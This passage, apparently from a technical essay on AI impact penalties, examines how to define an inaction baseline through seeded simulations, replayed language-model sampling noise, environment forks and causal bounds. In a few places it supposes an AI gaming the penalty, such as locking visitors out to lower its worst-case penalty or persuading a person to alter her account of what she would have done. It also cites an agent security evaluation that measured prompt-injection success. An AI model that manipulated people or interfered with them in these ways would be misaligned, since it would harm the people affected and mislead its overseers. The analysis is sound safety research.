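A traditional fix gives each type of event its own stream of random numbers, so that an extra birth, for example, doesn't disturb infections. But an extra infection still shifts the numbers used for all later infections. Klein and colleagues went further in Starsim, their program for simulating diseases. Each kind of decision, such as whether someone catches the disease or how long they stay ill, has its own stream. At every time step, the program moves each stream to a position that depends only on the date. Each simulated person also has an assigned slot and always takes the random number in that slot.

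Two runs may have different numbers of births, so Starsim uses a parent's random number to choose each newborn's slot. The same child then gets the same slot in both runs. Infection involves two people, so Starsim combines a random number from each.

Klein and colleagues compared this method with a single stream of random numbers in three simulations. The single-stream runs also shared seeds, so the comparison measures the benefit of matching random numbers to events. The table shows how many times more runs the single stream needed for the same precision.

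| Simulation | Outcome and conditions | Reduction in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment for severe bleeding after childbirth | Maternal deaths, 10% of mothers covered | 38-fold |
| | Maternal deaths, 90% covered | 3-fold |
| Vaccination against an infectious disease | Infections, 5% of people covered | More than 10-fold |
| | Infections, 90% covered | About 1.2-fold |
| Male circumcision to prevent HIV | Infections prevented after 5 years | 24-fold |
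| | Infections prevented after 20 years | 2.3-fold |
| | Infections prevented after 50 years | 1.4-fold |

The savings are largest when the intervention changes little, because most events then have an exact counterpart in the other run. They shrink in the HIV simulation because the programme eventually affects almost everyone. An inaction baseline that runs from the AI's first day would have the same problem, because the two worlds share fewer events over time, even if every random draw is matched to the right event.

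Badly matched pairs can be misleading. Continuing the circumcision programme appeared to cause infections in many single-stream pairs, but in very few once the random numbers matched. In the childbirth simulation, where people can't infect one another, the treatment never increased maternal deaths in a matched pair. An impact penalty based on the single-stream runs would have counted deaths the treatment didn't cause.

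*Event-keyed hashing*, which Buffalo and colleagues proposed in March 2026, does away with streams. The program computes each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

*U*ₑ = *g*(seed, label of event *e*)

The function *g* always gives the same number for the same seed and label, but it scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that the numbers for different labels behave like independent draws. In the house with four vases, the number for vase C would depend on the seed and a label such as "vase C, noon". The AI's choice of box would have a different label, so it couldn't change which numbers the other events get. If an event doesn't happen in one of the runs, the program doesn't look up its number in that run.

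The labels must be chosen carefully. If the label for a daily infection check leaves out the date, a person gets the same random draw every day. If it includes something the intervention changes, such as the day's number of cases, the draw changes whenever that number does, and the original problem returns. Numbering people in order of birth has a similar flaw, because one extra birth renumbers everyone born later. Buffalo and colleagues suggest building a child's label from the parent's label and the child's place among its siblings.

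### The programmer chooses the coupling

To label events, the programmer has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who has an appointment with a health worker in one run. In the other run, that worker is off sick and a colleague who poses exactly the same risk of infection takes over. If the label identifies the appointment, both runs use the same random draw and the patient's outcome is the same. If it identifies the patient and the worker, the run with the colleague uses a new draw, so the outcome can differ.

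The same choice arises in the vase room. Suppose Ann visits at noon if the AI is idle, but if the AI works, it delays her and Ben comes instead. Each has a 10% chance of breaking the vase. If the simulator labels the event "noon visit", the vase breaks in both runs or in neither, so the penalty is always 0. If it uses the separate labels "Ann's visit" and "Ben's visit", the outcomes are independent, so the average penalty is 0.18. Both labelings use event-keyed hashing correctly, and both give a breakage rate of 10% with and without the AI.

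Buffalo and colleagues say this is a modelling choice that software can't make automatically. They think the first kind of label is suitable when the model includes everything that makes one worker riskier than another, and the second when it may have left something out. That is sensible advice, but following it requires knowledge about workers or visitors that the breakage rates don't contain.

After the programmer has settled the labels, the code still has to turn each number into an outcome. A common way is to assign each outcome an interval between 0 and 1, as the monotone coupling does. If the code for an idle AI lists the outcomes as "broken, intact", the vase breaks when the number is below 0.10. If the code for the equal-risk policy lists them as "intact, broken", the vase breaks when the number is 0.90 or more.

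These two lines of code produce the swapped model. Listing the outcomes in the same order in both places produces the matched model. A programmer could switch between the two models while tidying the code, and every test of the breakage rates would still pass.

Buffalo and colleagues write their infection rule so that a person catches the disease when their random number is below their risk. A better vaccine can then prevent infections but never cause one, for any person and any seed. They observe that a simulation can therefore identify which infections were preventable, which no clinical trial can do. But this works because the rule builds in the monotonicity assumption, so the simulation's results for each person depend on that assumption.

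The same-seed baseline can also depend on how a software library samples from a probability distribution. Some methods keep generating random numbers until one is acceptable, so how many they use depends on the distribution. Unless each of those numbers has its own label, replacing such a method with an equally accurate one can change the baseline.

### Replaying a language model's luck

Language models are unusually well suited to replay because their randomness comes from software. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and separate code called the *sampler* uses random numbers to pick one. An engineer can record those numbers, unlike the chance events that determine whether a clumsy visitor has an accident.

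Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used this to study how a model's answer would have continued if one word had been different. Restarting the model after the changed word with the original seed doesn't work, because the first new token would get the random numbers that the original answer used for its first token, which is the shifted-stream problem again. So they saved the state of the random-number generator before every token. To replay an answer, they changed the word and then generated each later token with the random numbers used for the original token in that position.

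In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island and ends up losing everyone she loves. The researchers then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the story. With new noise, it diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, and the story diverged only once the captain spotted the island. In this version, Maeve is reunited there with her lost love. Since the noise was the same, the ending changed because the new name changed the model's probabilities. In a larger test on answers to 2,000 questions, text regenerated with the original noise was also closer to the original than text regenerated with new noise.

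But the replayed text depends on the sampler. Chatzi and colleagues mainly used the Gumbel-max mechanism, which tends to keep the original token unless its probability falls relative to others. They also tried the method that lays the tokens along a line in a fixed order and uses one random number to select a point on it. Any given token has the same probability under both samplers, so no user could tell them apart by reading the answers. But when they changed a word and replayed the noise, the second sampler produced text less like the original than Gumbel-max did.

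*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* covers text for which nobody saved the noise. In the abduction step, it randomly draws noise values from those that would have made the sampler choose each token in the text. Many noise values fit the same text, so one text can have several counterfactual versions.

The researchers used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. They took sentences from the original model and generated the versions the edited model would have produced with the same noise. Edits meant to change only how the model handled gender also changed unrelated sentences. Comparing two independent samples would have mixed these changes with ordinary variation in wording.

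If the engineer knows which sampler ran and has its saved state, "what would this program have written with the same noise?" has one correct answer, because the program is deterministic given that state. Inferring the noise from the output under the Gumbel-max assumption gives that answer only if the program used Gumbel-max. Whether the noise should stay the same is still disputed. On Beckers's view, every token depends on the prompt, so changing the prompt calls for new draws and a replay with the old noise answers a different question.

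### Agents that act on an environment

An agent's effects also depend on the system it acts on, where random events usually go unrecorded. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that manages a mobile-phone base station. An operator makes a request in plain language, a language model turns it into network settings, and the network returns measurements of speed and delay, which the model summarises in a report. The operator then wants to know what report a different request would have produced.

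To answer, the system replays the language model's saved noise with the new request, which gives the new settings. The network's noise is hidden, so a neural network trained on many simulated runs estimates it from the original run's settings and measurements. A simplified simulator of the network then applies the estimated noise to the new settings, and the language model writes the new report.

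Farzaneh and colleagues compared this method with two that ignore the original run and draw new random values. One used the simplified simulator, and the other had access to the network itself. The table gives the average error in the predicted measurements over 100 test cases.

| Method | Error in speed | Error in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated noise in the simplified simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 |
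| New luck in the network itself | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| New luck in the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Partial knowledge of the random noise in the original run therefore helped more than a perfect model of the network. When another language model chose which of the three reports best matched the true counterfactual report, it picked the one based on estimated noise in 92% of cases. Making the simulator more realistic reduced the errors further, and the first improvements reduced them most.

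The "network itself" in this experiment was also a simulator, but a more detailed one. The researchers obtained the true counterfactual by rerunning it with the new request and the original seed, so the errors measure how well the method recovers that simulator's same-seed baseline. Rewriting the simulator with the same probabilities but a different coupling would change the true counterfactuals, and therefore the method's errors.

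Farzaneh and colleagues can also produce a set of candidate reports that is guaranteed, at a rate the operator chooses, to include at least one acceptably close to the truth. Calibrating the guarantee requires cases where the true counterfactual is known, and they use half of their 300 examples for this. Such cases aren't available for a real base station, because nobody can rerun a particular afternoon's radio interference.

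### Forking the environment

In software environments, an engineer can do better than estimate hidden noise by saving the complete state of a computer's files and programs and restoring it later. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train agents that repair software faults. After an agent attempts a repair, the system returns to up to four of its decisions. For each one, it restores the files as they were, makes the agent do something else, and lets it continue to the end. The difference between the original result and the new one is used to measure how good the original decision was.

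A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way fixed 41.7% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test. With ordinary training it fixed 36.4%, and 36.7% when that training ran as long as the new method.

A fork gives the stepwise inaction baseline almost directly, by restoring the state before the AI's latest action and letting the simulation continue without that action. If the software behaves deterministically, there is only one result and no coupling to choose. To select training tasks that behave this way, Li and colleagues ran each task's known solution three times, with different seeds and test orders, and discarded any task whose results varied. This removed 6.8% of the tasks in one collection and 9.4% in another. Most of the tasks discarded from the first collection depended on accidents such as the order in which a program lists the members of a set.

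The filter removes the tasks for which a baseline would be hard to define. In practice, some randomness will get past any filter, so the researchers also tested replays with added nondeterminism, at rates of up to 10%, and found that the method's performance declined gradually.

Even in a deterministic environment, chance remains after a fork because the agent samples its later actions with new noise. A single comparison therefore mixes the effect of the changed decision with luck in the agent's later actions. This doesn't bias the training signal at a given decision, because the signal is the difference between two results, and its average doesn't depend on how the randomness in the two runs is coupled.

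New noise after the fork can inflate an impact penalty that uses the size of the difference. Suppose the agent has an even chance of repairing the fault after either of two decisions. The average difference in success is zero, but with new noise the results differ in half of all comparisons. To use forks with this penalty, the designer would have to leave the agent idle after the fork or replay the agent's later noise as well. Replaying the noise again raises the question of which sampler to use.

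### How well same-seed runs repeat

All these methods assume that running the same thing twice gives the same result. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list the reasons why a deployed agent may not repeat itself. A saved seed can reproduce the sampler's choices if the model, its input and the sampling settings are identical. But it doesn't keep web pages or databases from changing or connections from timing out, and it usually doesn't control the company's servers. Many servers process several users' requests in a batch, and which requests share a batch can slightly change the rounding in the model's arithmetic. The resulting tiny change in one token's probability may lead the agent to use a different tool.

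In November 2026, Bounite and Iklassov measured repeatability in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* by running seven agents on 400 security tests, each of which ends in a verdict on whether an attacker's instruction succeeded. On a server set up to be deterministic, every agent gave identical results when rerun with the same seed. With a new seed, up to 17% of an agent's verdicts changed.

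The seed in this study was the number Python uses to order the members of a set, and it determined the order in which the agent saw its tools. It was separate from token sampling, so someone who carefully saved the language model's sampling noise could easily have forgotten to save this seed.

When the server processed requests in batches, between 1.4% and 6.3% of verdicts changed even though the seed was the same, compared with 6.7% to 15.1% with a new seed. If an impact penalty counted each changed verdict as 1, an unaltered agent would have an average penalty of 0.014 to 0.063 per test. The designer can measure this false penalty by rerunning the unaltered agent, but that won't show which changes in a later comparison are false.

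The overall success rate of the attacks was much steadier. It moved by at most 5 percentage points when the seed changed, because the attacks that newly succeeded largely offset those that newly failed. Bounite and Iklassov thus found in real software the cancellation that separates the two kinds of penalty. An average-first penalty would have included little of the change, while a compare-first penalty would have counted each altered verdict.

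### From the simulator to the real room

Rerunning a simulator with the same seed gives a definite baseline if the simulator labels its events and repeats reliably. An idle AI then gets a penalty of zero, and the designer can identify exactly which vases a working AI broke, because the simulated room consists only of code and its numbers.

Suppose two teams build simulators of the same real room, one using the matched model and the other the swapped model, and each trains an AI with a same-seed penalty. Both simulators fit every experiment in the room, but they can rank the same policies in opposite orders. The second team's AI could therefore learn to prefer a policy that breaks more vases, and the teams could not determine whose baseline was right by running more trials in the room.

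A team can defend its coupling better if the random numbers represent things that exist before the AI acts. Suppose the seed sets when a visitor arrives, how fast they walk and whether they trip on the rug, and simulated physics determines the rest. The programmer then doesn't choose separately what each number does when the AI is idle and when it works, because the physics determines the effect of the same stumble in both cases. The team could also use cameras and force sensors in the real room to check whether stumbles break vases as the simulator predicts, but it would have no comparable check for a program that just draws "broken" or "intact" at the end of each run.

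Once the AI is working in the real room, there is no seed to reuse. The designer has to estimate the visitor's luck from what happened, as Farzaneh and colleagues did for the network, and the estimate relies on the simulator's rule for turning luck into outcomes. If that rule gives the wrong breakage rates, the designer will eventually be able to detect the error from records of broken and intact vases. But no amount of these records can reveal an error in how the rule pairs outcomes if the rates are right.

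## How far can the answer be bounded without choosing a coupling?

A designer who doesn't want to choose a coupling can calculate the answer under every coupling that fits the experiments and report the range. The width of this range depends mostly on the breakage rates. The range rules out two thirds of the possible answers for a vase that breaks under the higher-risk policy, but none for a vase that breaks under the equal-risk policy.

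### Limits on the probability of two events

Let *p* be the probability that the vase breaks when the AI works, and *q* the probability that it breaks when the AI is idle. Experiments give both numbers but not the probability that the same vase would break either way. That probability can't be larger than *p* or *q*, since breaking both ways is a special case of each. It also can't be too small. The probability of breaking in at least one of the two cases is *p* + *q* minus the probability of breaking in both, and this can't exceed 1. Together these give

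max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(breaks either way) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range is correct without further data or assumptions. We can see this by representing luck as a point on a line from 0 to 1. The vase breaks under the AI's policy if the point falls in a stretch of length *p* at the left end, and under inaction if it falls in a stretch of length *q*. The two stretches overlap most when the second is also at the left end, and least when it is at the right end. Sliding it from one end to the other gives every overlap in between.

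The same reasoning works for any two events. For "breaks with the AI at work" and "survives with the AI idle", *q* becomes 1 − *q*.

### A vase that has broken

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, bound the *probability of necessity*. This is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without an action, given that both occurred. Here it is the chance that a vase which broke while the AI was working would have survived if the AI had been idle. To get the bounds, take the limits on "breaks with the AI, survives without it" and divide by *p*, the probability of what was observed:

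max(0, 1 − *q*/*p*) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − *q*)/*p*)

This version assumes that something like a coin toss decides when the AI runs, so that the days with the AI are no riskier than the others.

For the higher-risk policy, *p* is 0.30 and *q* is 0.10, so the probability of necessity is between 2/3 and 1. For the equal-risk policy, *p* and *q* are both 0.10, so the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

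If a policy raises the risk of breakage, the AI must have caused some of the breakages. In 1,000 runs of the higher-risk policy, about 300 vases break, and about 100 would have broken in those runs under inaction. Even if all 100 are among the 300, the other 200 broke because of the AI. In 1,000 runs of the equal-risk policy, about 100 vases break, and about 100 would have broken under inaction. These could be the same 100 vases or 100 different ones.

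The lower limit on the probability of necessity depends only on *p*/*q*, which epidemiologists call the relative risk. This limit exceeds 50% when the AI more than doubles the breakage rate. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before finding someone legally responsible. They consider this rule conservative because the probability of necessity can be well above its lower limit.

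Surviving vases are easier to judge than broken ones, even when the risk of breaking is 10% under both action and inaction. The chance that the AI saved a surviving vase is at most 0.10/0.90, or about 11%, because only 10% of vases would have broken under inaction.

If we assume monotonicity, meaning that the AI never saves a vase, each range shrinks to its lower limit, so we blame the AI for as few broken vases as the data allow.

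The calculation also assumes that every vase has a definite outcome under both courses of action. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that this kind of deterministic model is not a good approximation for quantum systems.

### Evidence that narrows the range

People's own choices can provide information that a randomised experiment lacks. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug is rarely to blame. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died.

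In Tian and Pearl's example, 1,000 of 2,000 patients choose the drug. According to the experiment, 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took it. Since 28 non-users died, none of the users would have died without the drug. The drug therefore killed both of the users who died, and the probability of necessity is exactly 1. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers to get this result.

Records of choices can also weaken the case against an AI. In the earlier example, staff decide each morning whether to run the AI. On the days they chose to run it, 16% of vases would have broken if it had been idle. If 30% of vases broke on those days, the lower limit is 1 − 0.16/0.30, or 47%, instead of 67%. Shu and Li (2026) explain in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that such records add nothing to the experiment when a coin toss decides whether the AI runs.

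Facts about the occasion can also narrow the range. Suppose a camera in the earlier room shows that clumsy visitors come on 20% of days and that, with the AI idle, the vase breaks on half of those days and no others. With the AI at work, it breaks on 20% of the clumsy days and 7.5% of the rest. The vase still breaks on 10% of days under either policy, so without the camera the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0 to 1. With the camera, the designer can see that 60% of the vases broken under the AI's policy broke on days without a clumsy visitor, when they would not have broken had the AI been idle. The probability of necessity across all the broken vases is therefore at least 60%. For a single broken vase, it is exactly 1 if the visitor was steady, and still anywhere from 0 to 1 if the visitor was clumsy.

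Three papers from 2026 extend this idea. Shu, Lei and Li (2026), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, use background facts and intermediate steps to tighten the bounds when there are more than two outcomes. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds when only part of the causal diagram is known. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) tightens the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, without assuming monotonicity.

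Maringgele and Etesami put experiments and assumptions into the same calculation. They treat each as a constraint that rules out some causal models, and give each a cost, which for an assumption is the burden of committing to it. This is convenient, but the two kinds of constraint are not equally trustworthy, because a monotonicity assumption can be false even when it narrows the range as much as a good experiment.

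### Listing every response pattern

The range is harder to find when there are more outcomes, more actions or a more complicated causal diagram. In principle, the designer has to search every causal model that fits the data, including models whose noise can take infinitely many values.

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, proved that a finite search is enough when the observed variables have finitely many values. The noise matters for the vase only through the outcome it produces under each action. With two actions and two outcomes, there are only four *response patterns*, the same four as the values of Pearl's response variable for the vase. We can sort every possible state of the visitor, the shelf and the air into these four groups and ignore the differences within each group. A *canonical causal model*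 does this for a whole causal diagram. Its noise ranges over a complete list of response patterns, and only their probabilities are unknown.

Bounding a counterfactual then becomes an optimisation problem. For the higher-risk policy, let *w*₁ be the probability that the vase breaks either way, *w*₂ that it breaks only if the AI works, *w*₃ that it breaks only if the AI is idle, and *w*₄ that it survives either way. The experiments require that

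*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 0.30

*w*₁ + *w*₃ = 0.10

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ = 1

with none of the four below zero. The probability of necessity is *w*₂/0.30. Since *w*₁ can be anything from 0 to 0.10, *w*₂ is between 0.20 and 0.30, and we get the range from 2/3 to 1 again.

In a Markov decision process, a response pattern has to give the next state for every combination of current state and action. With |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, the number of patterns is

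|*S*|^(|*S*||*A*|)

Two states and two actions give 16 patterns, and three states and two actions give 729. A four-by-four grid with four possible moves has 16 states, which gives 16⁶⁴ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷, too many for any computer to list.

The problem is linear here because each step has a single source of noise. In diagrams where several independent sources act together, their probabilities multiply, and solving the resulting polynomial problem can take exponentially long. Zhang and colleagues therefore also offer an approximation. They draw many causal models at random from those that are plausible given the data, calculate the counterfactual in each, and report the range. In one test, with three variables of ten values each and 1,000 samples of data, the true counterfactual probability was 0.64 and the reported range was 0.49 to 0.85. Only the ends of such a range are informative,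 because where the sampled answers cluster between them depends on the starting assumptions about which models are likely, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that.

For a single decision, Shu and Li proved in October 2026 that simple formulas give the sharp bounds for any number of actions and outcomes. If the data come from a randomised experiment, the formulas extend the two-event limits. The probability that *k* actions would each have a particular outcome is at most the smallest of the *k* separate probabilities, and at least their sum minus (*k* − 1). The vase survives with probability 0.90 under inaction, 0.90 under the equal-risk policy and 0.70 under the higher-risk policy. It would therefore survive all three on between 50% and 70% of occasions, so the choice between them makes no difference to the vase at least half the time.

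### Closed-form bounds for decision processes

The enormous list of patterns turns out to be unnecessary for Markov decision processes too. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, reduced the optimisation problem to formulas. Let *P* be the probability of the transition that actually happened, and *P*′ the ordinary probability of some outcome under a different action or from a different state. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome is between

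max(0, (*P*′ − (1 − *P*))/*P*) and min(1, *P*′/*P*)

These bounds are again the limits on a joint probability, divided by the probability of what happened. The proof builds a causal model by adding one combination of state and action at a time. Each new combination splits the existing patterns into finer ones without changing their total probabilities. The bounds for a combination therefore depend only on its own probabilities and those of the observed combination.

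These ranges are often too wide to be useful, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. Under the first, counterfactual stability, an outcome can change only to one whose probability the other action multiplies by a larger factor. Under the second, counterfactual monotonicity, an outcome that occurred must be at least as likely in the counterfactual world as it ordinarily is there, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't must be no more likely than it ordinarily is there. This second assumption is different from assuming that the AI never saves a vase.

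Lally and colleagues motivate the second assumption with a small example. A system can move from its first state to outcome 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moves to outcome 1. From another state, it would have had a 0.4 probability of outcome 0 and a 0.6 probability of outcome 2. Given the observed move, the Gumbel-max mechanism raises the probability of outcome 2 from 0.6 to 0.65. Lally and colleagues think it should stay at 0.6, because outcomes 0 and 2 were equally likely in the first state, so the fact that neither occurred doesn't favor one over the other. This is reasonable, but the data alone allow any probability from 0 to 1.

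In the vase room, both assumptions together imply that if the vase breaks under the higher-risk policy, the chance that it would have survived inaction is between 2/3 and 0.90. The upper limit falls from 1 because a vase that broke under the policy must still have at least the ordinary 10% chance of breaking under inaction. If the vase breaks under the equal-risk policy, the assumptions narrow the chance that it would have survived inaction from a range of 0 to 1 to exactly 0, without any new evidence about the room.

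In the earlier case with only two outcomes, stability determined the whole coupling and gave exactly 2/3 for the higher-risk policy. The range here is wider because Lally and colleagues apply the stability condition only to the outcome that actually occurred. Applying it to the vases that survive as well would remove all values above 2/3.

The bounds make it possible to plan cautiously. Given a record of what an AI did, Lally and colleagues calculate a range for the probability of every counterfactual transition, then look for the policy with the best expected reward when each probability takes its least favourable value in the range. In five simulated environments, they compared this cautious policy with one based on the Gumbel-max mechanism. The table shows the average width of the ranges, and each policy's average reward under the least favourable causal model that satisfies both assumptions.

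| Environment | Width, no assumptions | Width, both assumptions | Worst-case reward, cautious policy | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, more predictable | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, less predictable | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

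The cautious policy had to come out ahead in this comparison because it maximises the quantity in the last two columns. The size of the gap is more interesting, especially for sepsis, where a policy that relies on one coupling could do much worse if that coupling is wrong. But for one simulated sepsis patient whose treatment had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the cautious one.

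Predictability affects the widths of the ranges much more than the assumptions do. In the more predictable GridWorld, the observed outcome was usually the likely one, and most of the ranges are narrow even with no assumptions.

The formulas are also faster than the Gumbel-max method, which has to estimate its counterfactual probabilities by sampling. Calculating the ranges took 0.4 seconds for Frozen Lake and 688 seconds for sepsis, compared with 100 and 2,940 seconds for Gumbel-max. Across the five environments, the formulas were between 4 and 251 times faster.

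### When the transition probabilities are estimates

These formulas treat the transition probabilities as known. Lally and colleagues (October 2026) allow for probabilities estimated from data, each with its own confidence interval. They find the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that values within those intervals allow, while requiring the outcome probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the designer has 1,000 runs of inaction and 1,000 of the higher-risk policy. The 95% confidence intervals for the breakage rates are about 0.08 to 0.12 under inaction and 0.27 to 0.33 under the policy. With no assumptions about the coupling, the least favourable values in these intervals lower the bottom of the range from 67% to 1 − 0.12/0.27, or about 56%. More runs would bring it back towards 67%, but not above it.

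The ranges have at least the same confidence level as the intervals, provided that stability and monotonicity hold. For example, if the intervals have a 90% chance of containing all the true transition probabilities, the ranges have at least a 90% chance of containing the true counterfactual ones.

A test in the more predictable GridWorld separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Lally and colleagues bounded the reward that a good policy would have earned when a worse policy was used instead. The true average was 333.

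| Simulated paths used to learn the model | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 | 138 |

A hundred times more data removes most of the statistical uncertainty, but a width of 138 would remain however much data there was.

Checking that the bounds contain 333 tests the method but not the two assumptions about the coupling, because counterfactual results averaged over all possible observations equal the ordinary expected result under any coupling. The Gumbel-max estimate passed a similar check in the first paper for the same reason.

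Policies learned from 100,000 paths were nearly as good in the worst case as policies based on the exact probabilities. In Frozen Lake, the learned policies had an average worst-case reward of 34.6, compared with 34.7 using the exact probabilities and −4.8 using Gumbel-max. Lally and colleagues also looked for the fewest changes to an AI's actions that would have guaranteed a better result. On one GridWorld path that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it. The number of changes that seemed sufficient under the Gumbel-max model was often too small to guarantee the result under the bounds.

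### How the range grows over many steps

An inaction baseline may cover thousands of steps, and a narrow range at each step can become a very wide one by the end. Suppose a vase faces a 10% risk of breaking at every step, whether the AI follows the equal-risk policy or does nothing. The AI works for ten steps and the vase survives them all. At each step, given that the vase survived with the AI at work, the chance that it would also have survived inaction is between 8/9 and 1. The chance that it would have survived all ten steps of inaction is therefore between (8/9)¹⁰ and 1:

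| Steps | Lowest chance of surviving inaction | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% |
| 10 | 31% | 100% |
| 30 | 3% | 100% |

Each step adds only 11 percentage points of uncertainty, but this accumulates, and after thirty steps the designer can say almost nothing about the baseline vase. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this accumulation because it restarts from the actual state at every step.

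Calculating the bounds one step at a time can also make the range wider than the data require. As Lally and colleagues acknowledge, the least favourable case may combine probabilities from different causal models. Suppose the vase breaks on both Monday and Tuesday under the equal-risk policy, and the room works in the same way on both days. We want the chance that exactly one vase would have survived inaction. If each would have survived with probability *x*, the answer is 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is never more than 50%. But bounding each day separately allows the matched model for Monday and the swapped model for Tuesday, which gives an upper limit of 100%. The wider range still contains every correct answer.

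### Using the bounds in an impact penalty

Lally and colleagues designed their bounds for explaining and improving past decisions. To use such bounds in an impact penalty, a designer has to turn a range into something the AI can act on. The table gives the lowest and highest average penalty for each option, with no assumptions about the coupling. The penalty is 1 whenever the vase's condition differs from its condition under inaction. In the third row, the AI locks the door before doing its task, and the vase never breaks.

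| Option | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Equal-risk policy | 0 | 0.20 |
| Do the task with the door locked | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Higher-risk policy | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Subtracting the best case gives the average-first penalty again, so the AI that breaks as many vases as it saves pays nothing.

Subtracting the worst case penalizes that AI but has two bad effects, the first of which is a strong bias towards doing nothing. An idle AI has a penalty of exactly 0. Any other action, even a harmless one, adds at least 0.10 to the penalty for every vase it might affect, because the designer can't prove from breakage rates that the action is harmless. With thirty such vases, the penalty is at least 3. The designer can exempt a vase in another building by leaving out the arrow from the AI's action to that vase in the causal diagram, but that is an assumption about the coupling.

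The other bad effect appears when the AI acts, either because someone has ruled out idleness or because the task reward is high enough. As long as *p* + *q* is no more than 1, the worst-case penalty is *p* + *q*. The AI can't change *q*, so it minimizes the penalty by making *p* as small as possible, and it will lock visitors out to prevent the breakages they would have caused. The inaction baseline was supposed to remove this incentive to interfere.

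The planning experiments show a similar bias towards the one option whose result is certain. In the less predictable GridWorld, the cautious policy of Lally and colleagues kept to the recorded actions unless it could guarantee a better result by changing them. Repeating those actions is the certain option for their planner, as doing nothing is for an AI with a worst-case penalty.

A designer could also keep the whole range and let the AI prefer one option to another only when their ranges don't overlap. The equal-risk policy then beats the higher-risk policy, though the two could tie at 0.20. But a policy that breaks 15% of vases has a range of 0.05 to 0.25, which overlaps the equal-risk policy's, so the AI would need another rule or a person to decide between the two policies.

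One compromise is a weighted average of the two ends. If the worst case has weight *λ*, the equal-risk policy's penalty is 0.20*λ*, while the penalty for doing the task with the door locked is still 0.10, so the AI has no reason to lock the door if *λ* is below one half. It would receive the same penalty whether it never touched the vase or broke vases as often as it saved them, because the breakage rates are the same in both cases.

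Adding stability and monotonicity would cut the equal-risk policy's range to exactly 0, which has the same drawback as subtracting the best case.

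## What if the randomness comes from other agents?

So far, we could have replaced the visitor to the vase room with a gust of wind, because nothing depended on what the visitor saw, expected or wanted. But people change their plans when they notice an AI at work, and other AIs can too. The baseline has to include what they would have decided without the AI, and the AI may be able to influence those decisions deliberately.

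Suppose Ann is the only visitor. She decides on a whim at the door whether to come in, and she knocks over the vase whenever she comes in. The door is glass, so she can see whether the AI is working or idle, but she comes in on 10% of days either way. The AI never touches the vase.

### Whims and ways of responding

A structural causal model splits Ann's decision into two parts:

decision = *f*(what she sees, *U*)

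Here *U* is Ann's whim that day and *f* is how she responds. In the matched model, she ignores the AI and comes in whenever *U* is below 0.10. In the swapped model, she comes in for quiet if the room is empty and *U* is below 0.10, or for company if the AI is there and *U* is 0.90 or more. If she breaks the vase while the AI is working, then without the AI she would still have broken it in the matched model, but would have stayed out in the swapped model.

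A force sensor on the shelf can help settle this question for physical noise, but no instrument records a whim separately from the decision it led to. Ann could write down at breakfast whether she means to visit, but the note wouldn't include anything she decides at the door. If someone asks her later what she would have done, she can only guess, and a persuasive AI could influence her guess.

The split between response and noise also depends on what the designer records. Ann's desire for company is part of how she responds if the recorded state includes her mood, and noise if it doesn't. Another AI is easier to study in one respect, because an engineer can save its sampler's random numbers, but whether to reuse them after its input changes is still disputed.

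People, unlike the wind, can also exploit the penalty. If Ann knows that the AI loses reward when she changes her plans, she can threaten to change them unless it does what she wants.

### Effects that pass through other agents

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure how much of an action's effect passes through the people or AIs who respond to it. They use a multi-agent Markov decision process, in which every agent chooses an action based on the current state, and the state and all the actions together determine the chances of each next state. They turn this into a causal model by giving each state, and each agent's action at each step, its own noise:

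*A*ᵢ,ₜ = *f*(*S*ₜ, *U*ᵢ,ₜ)

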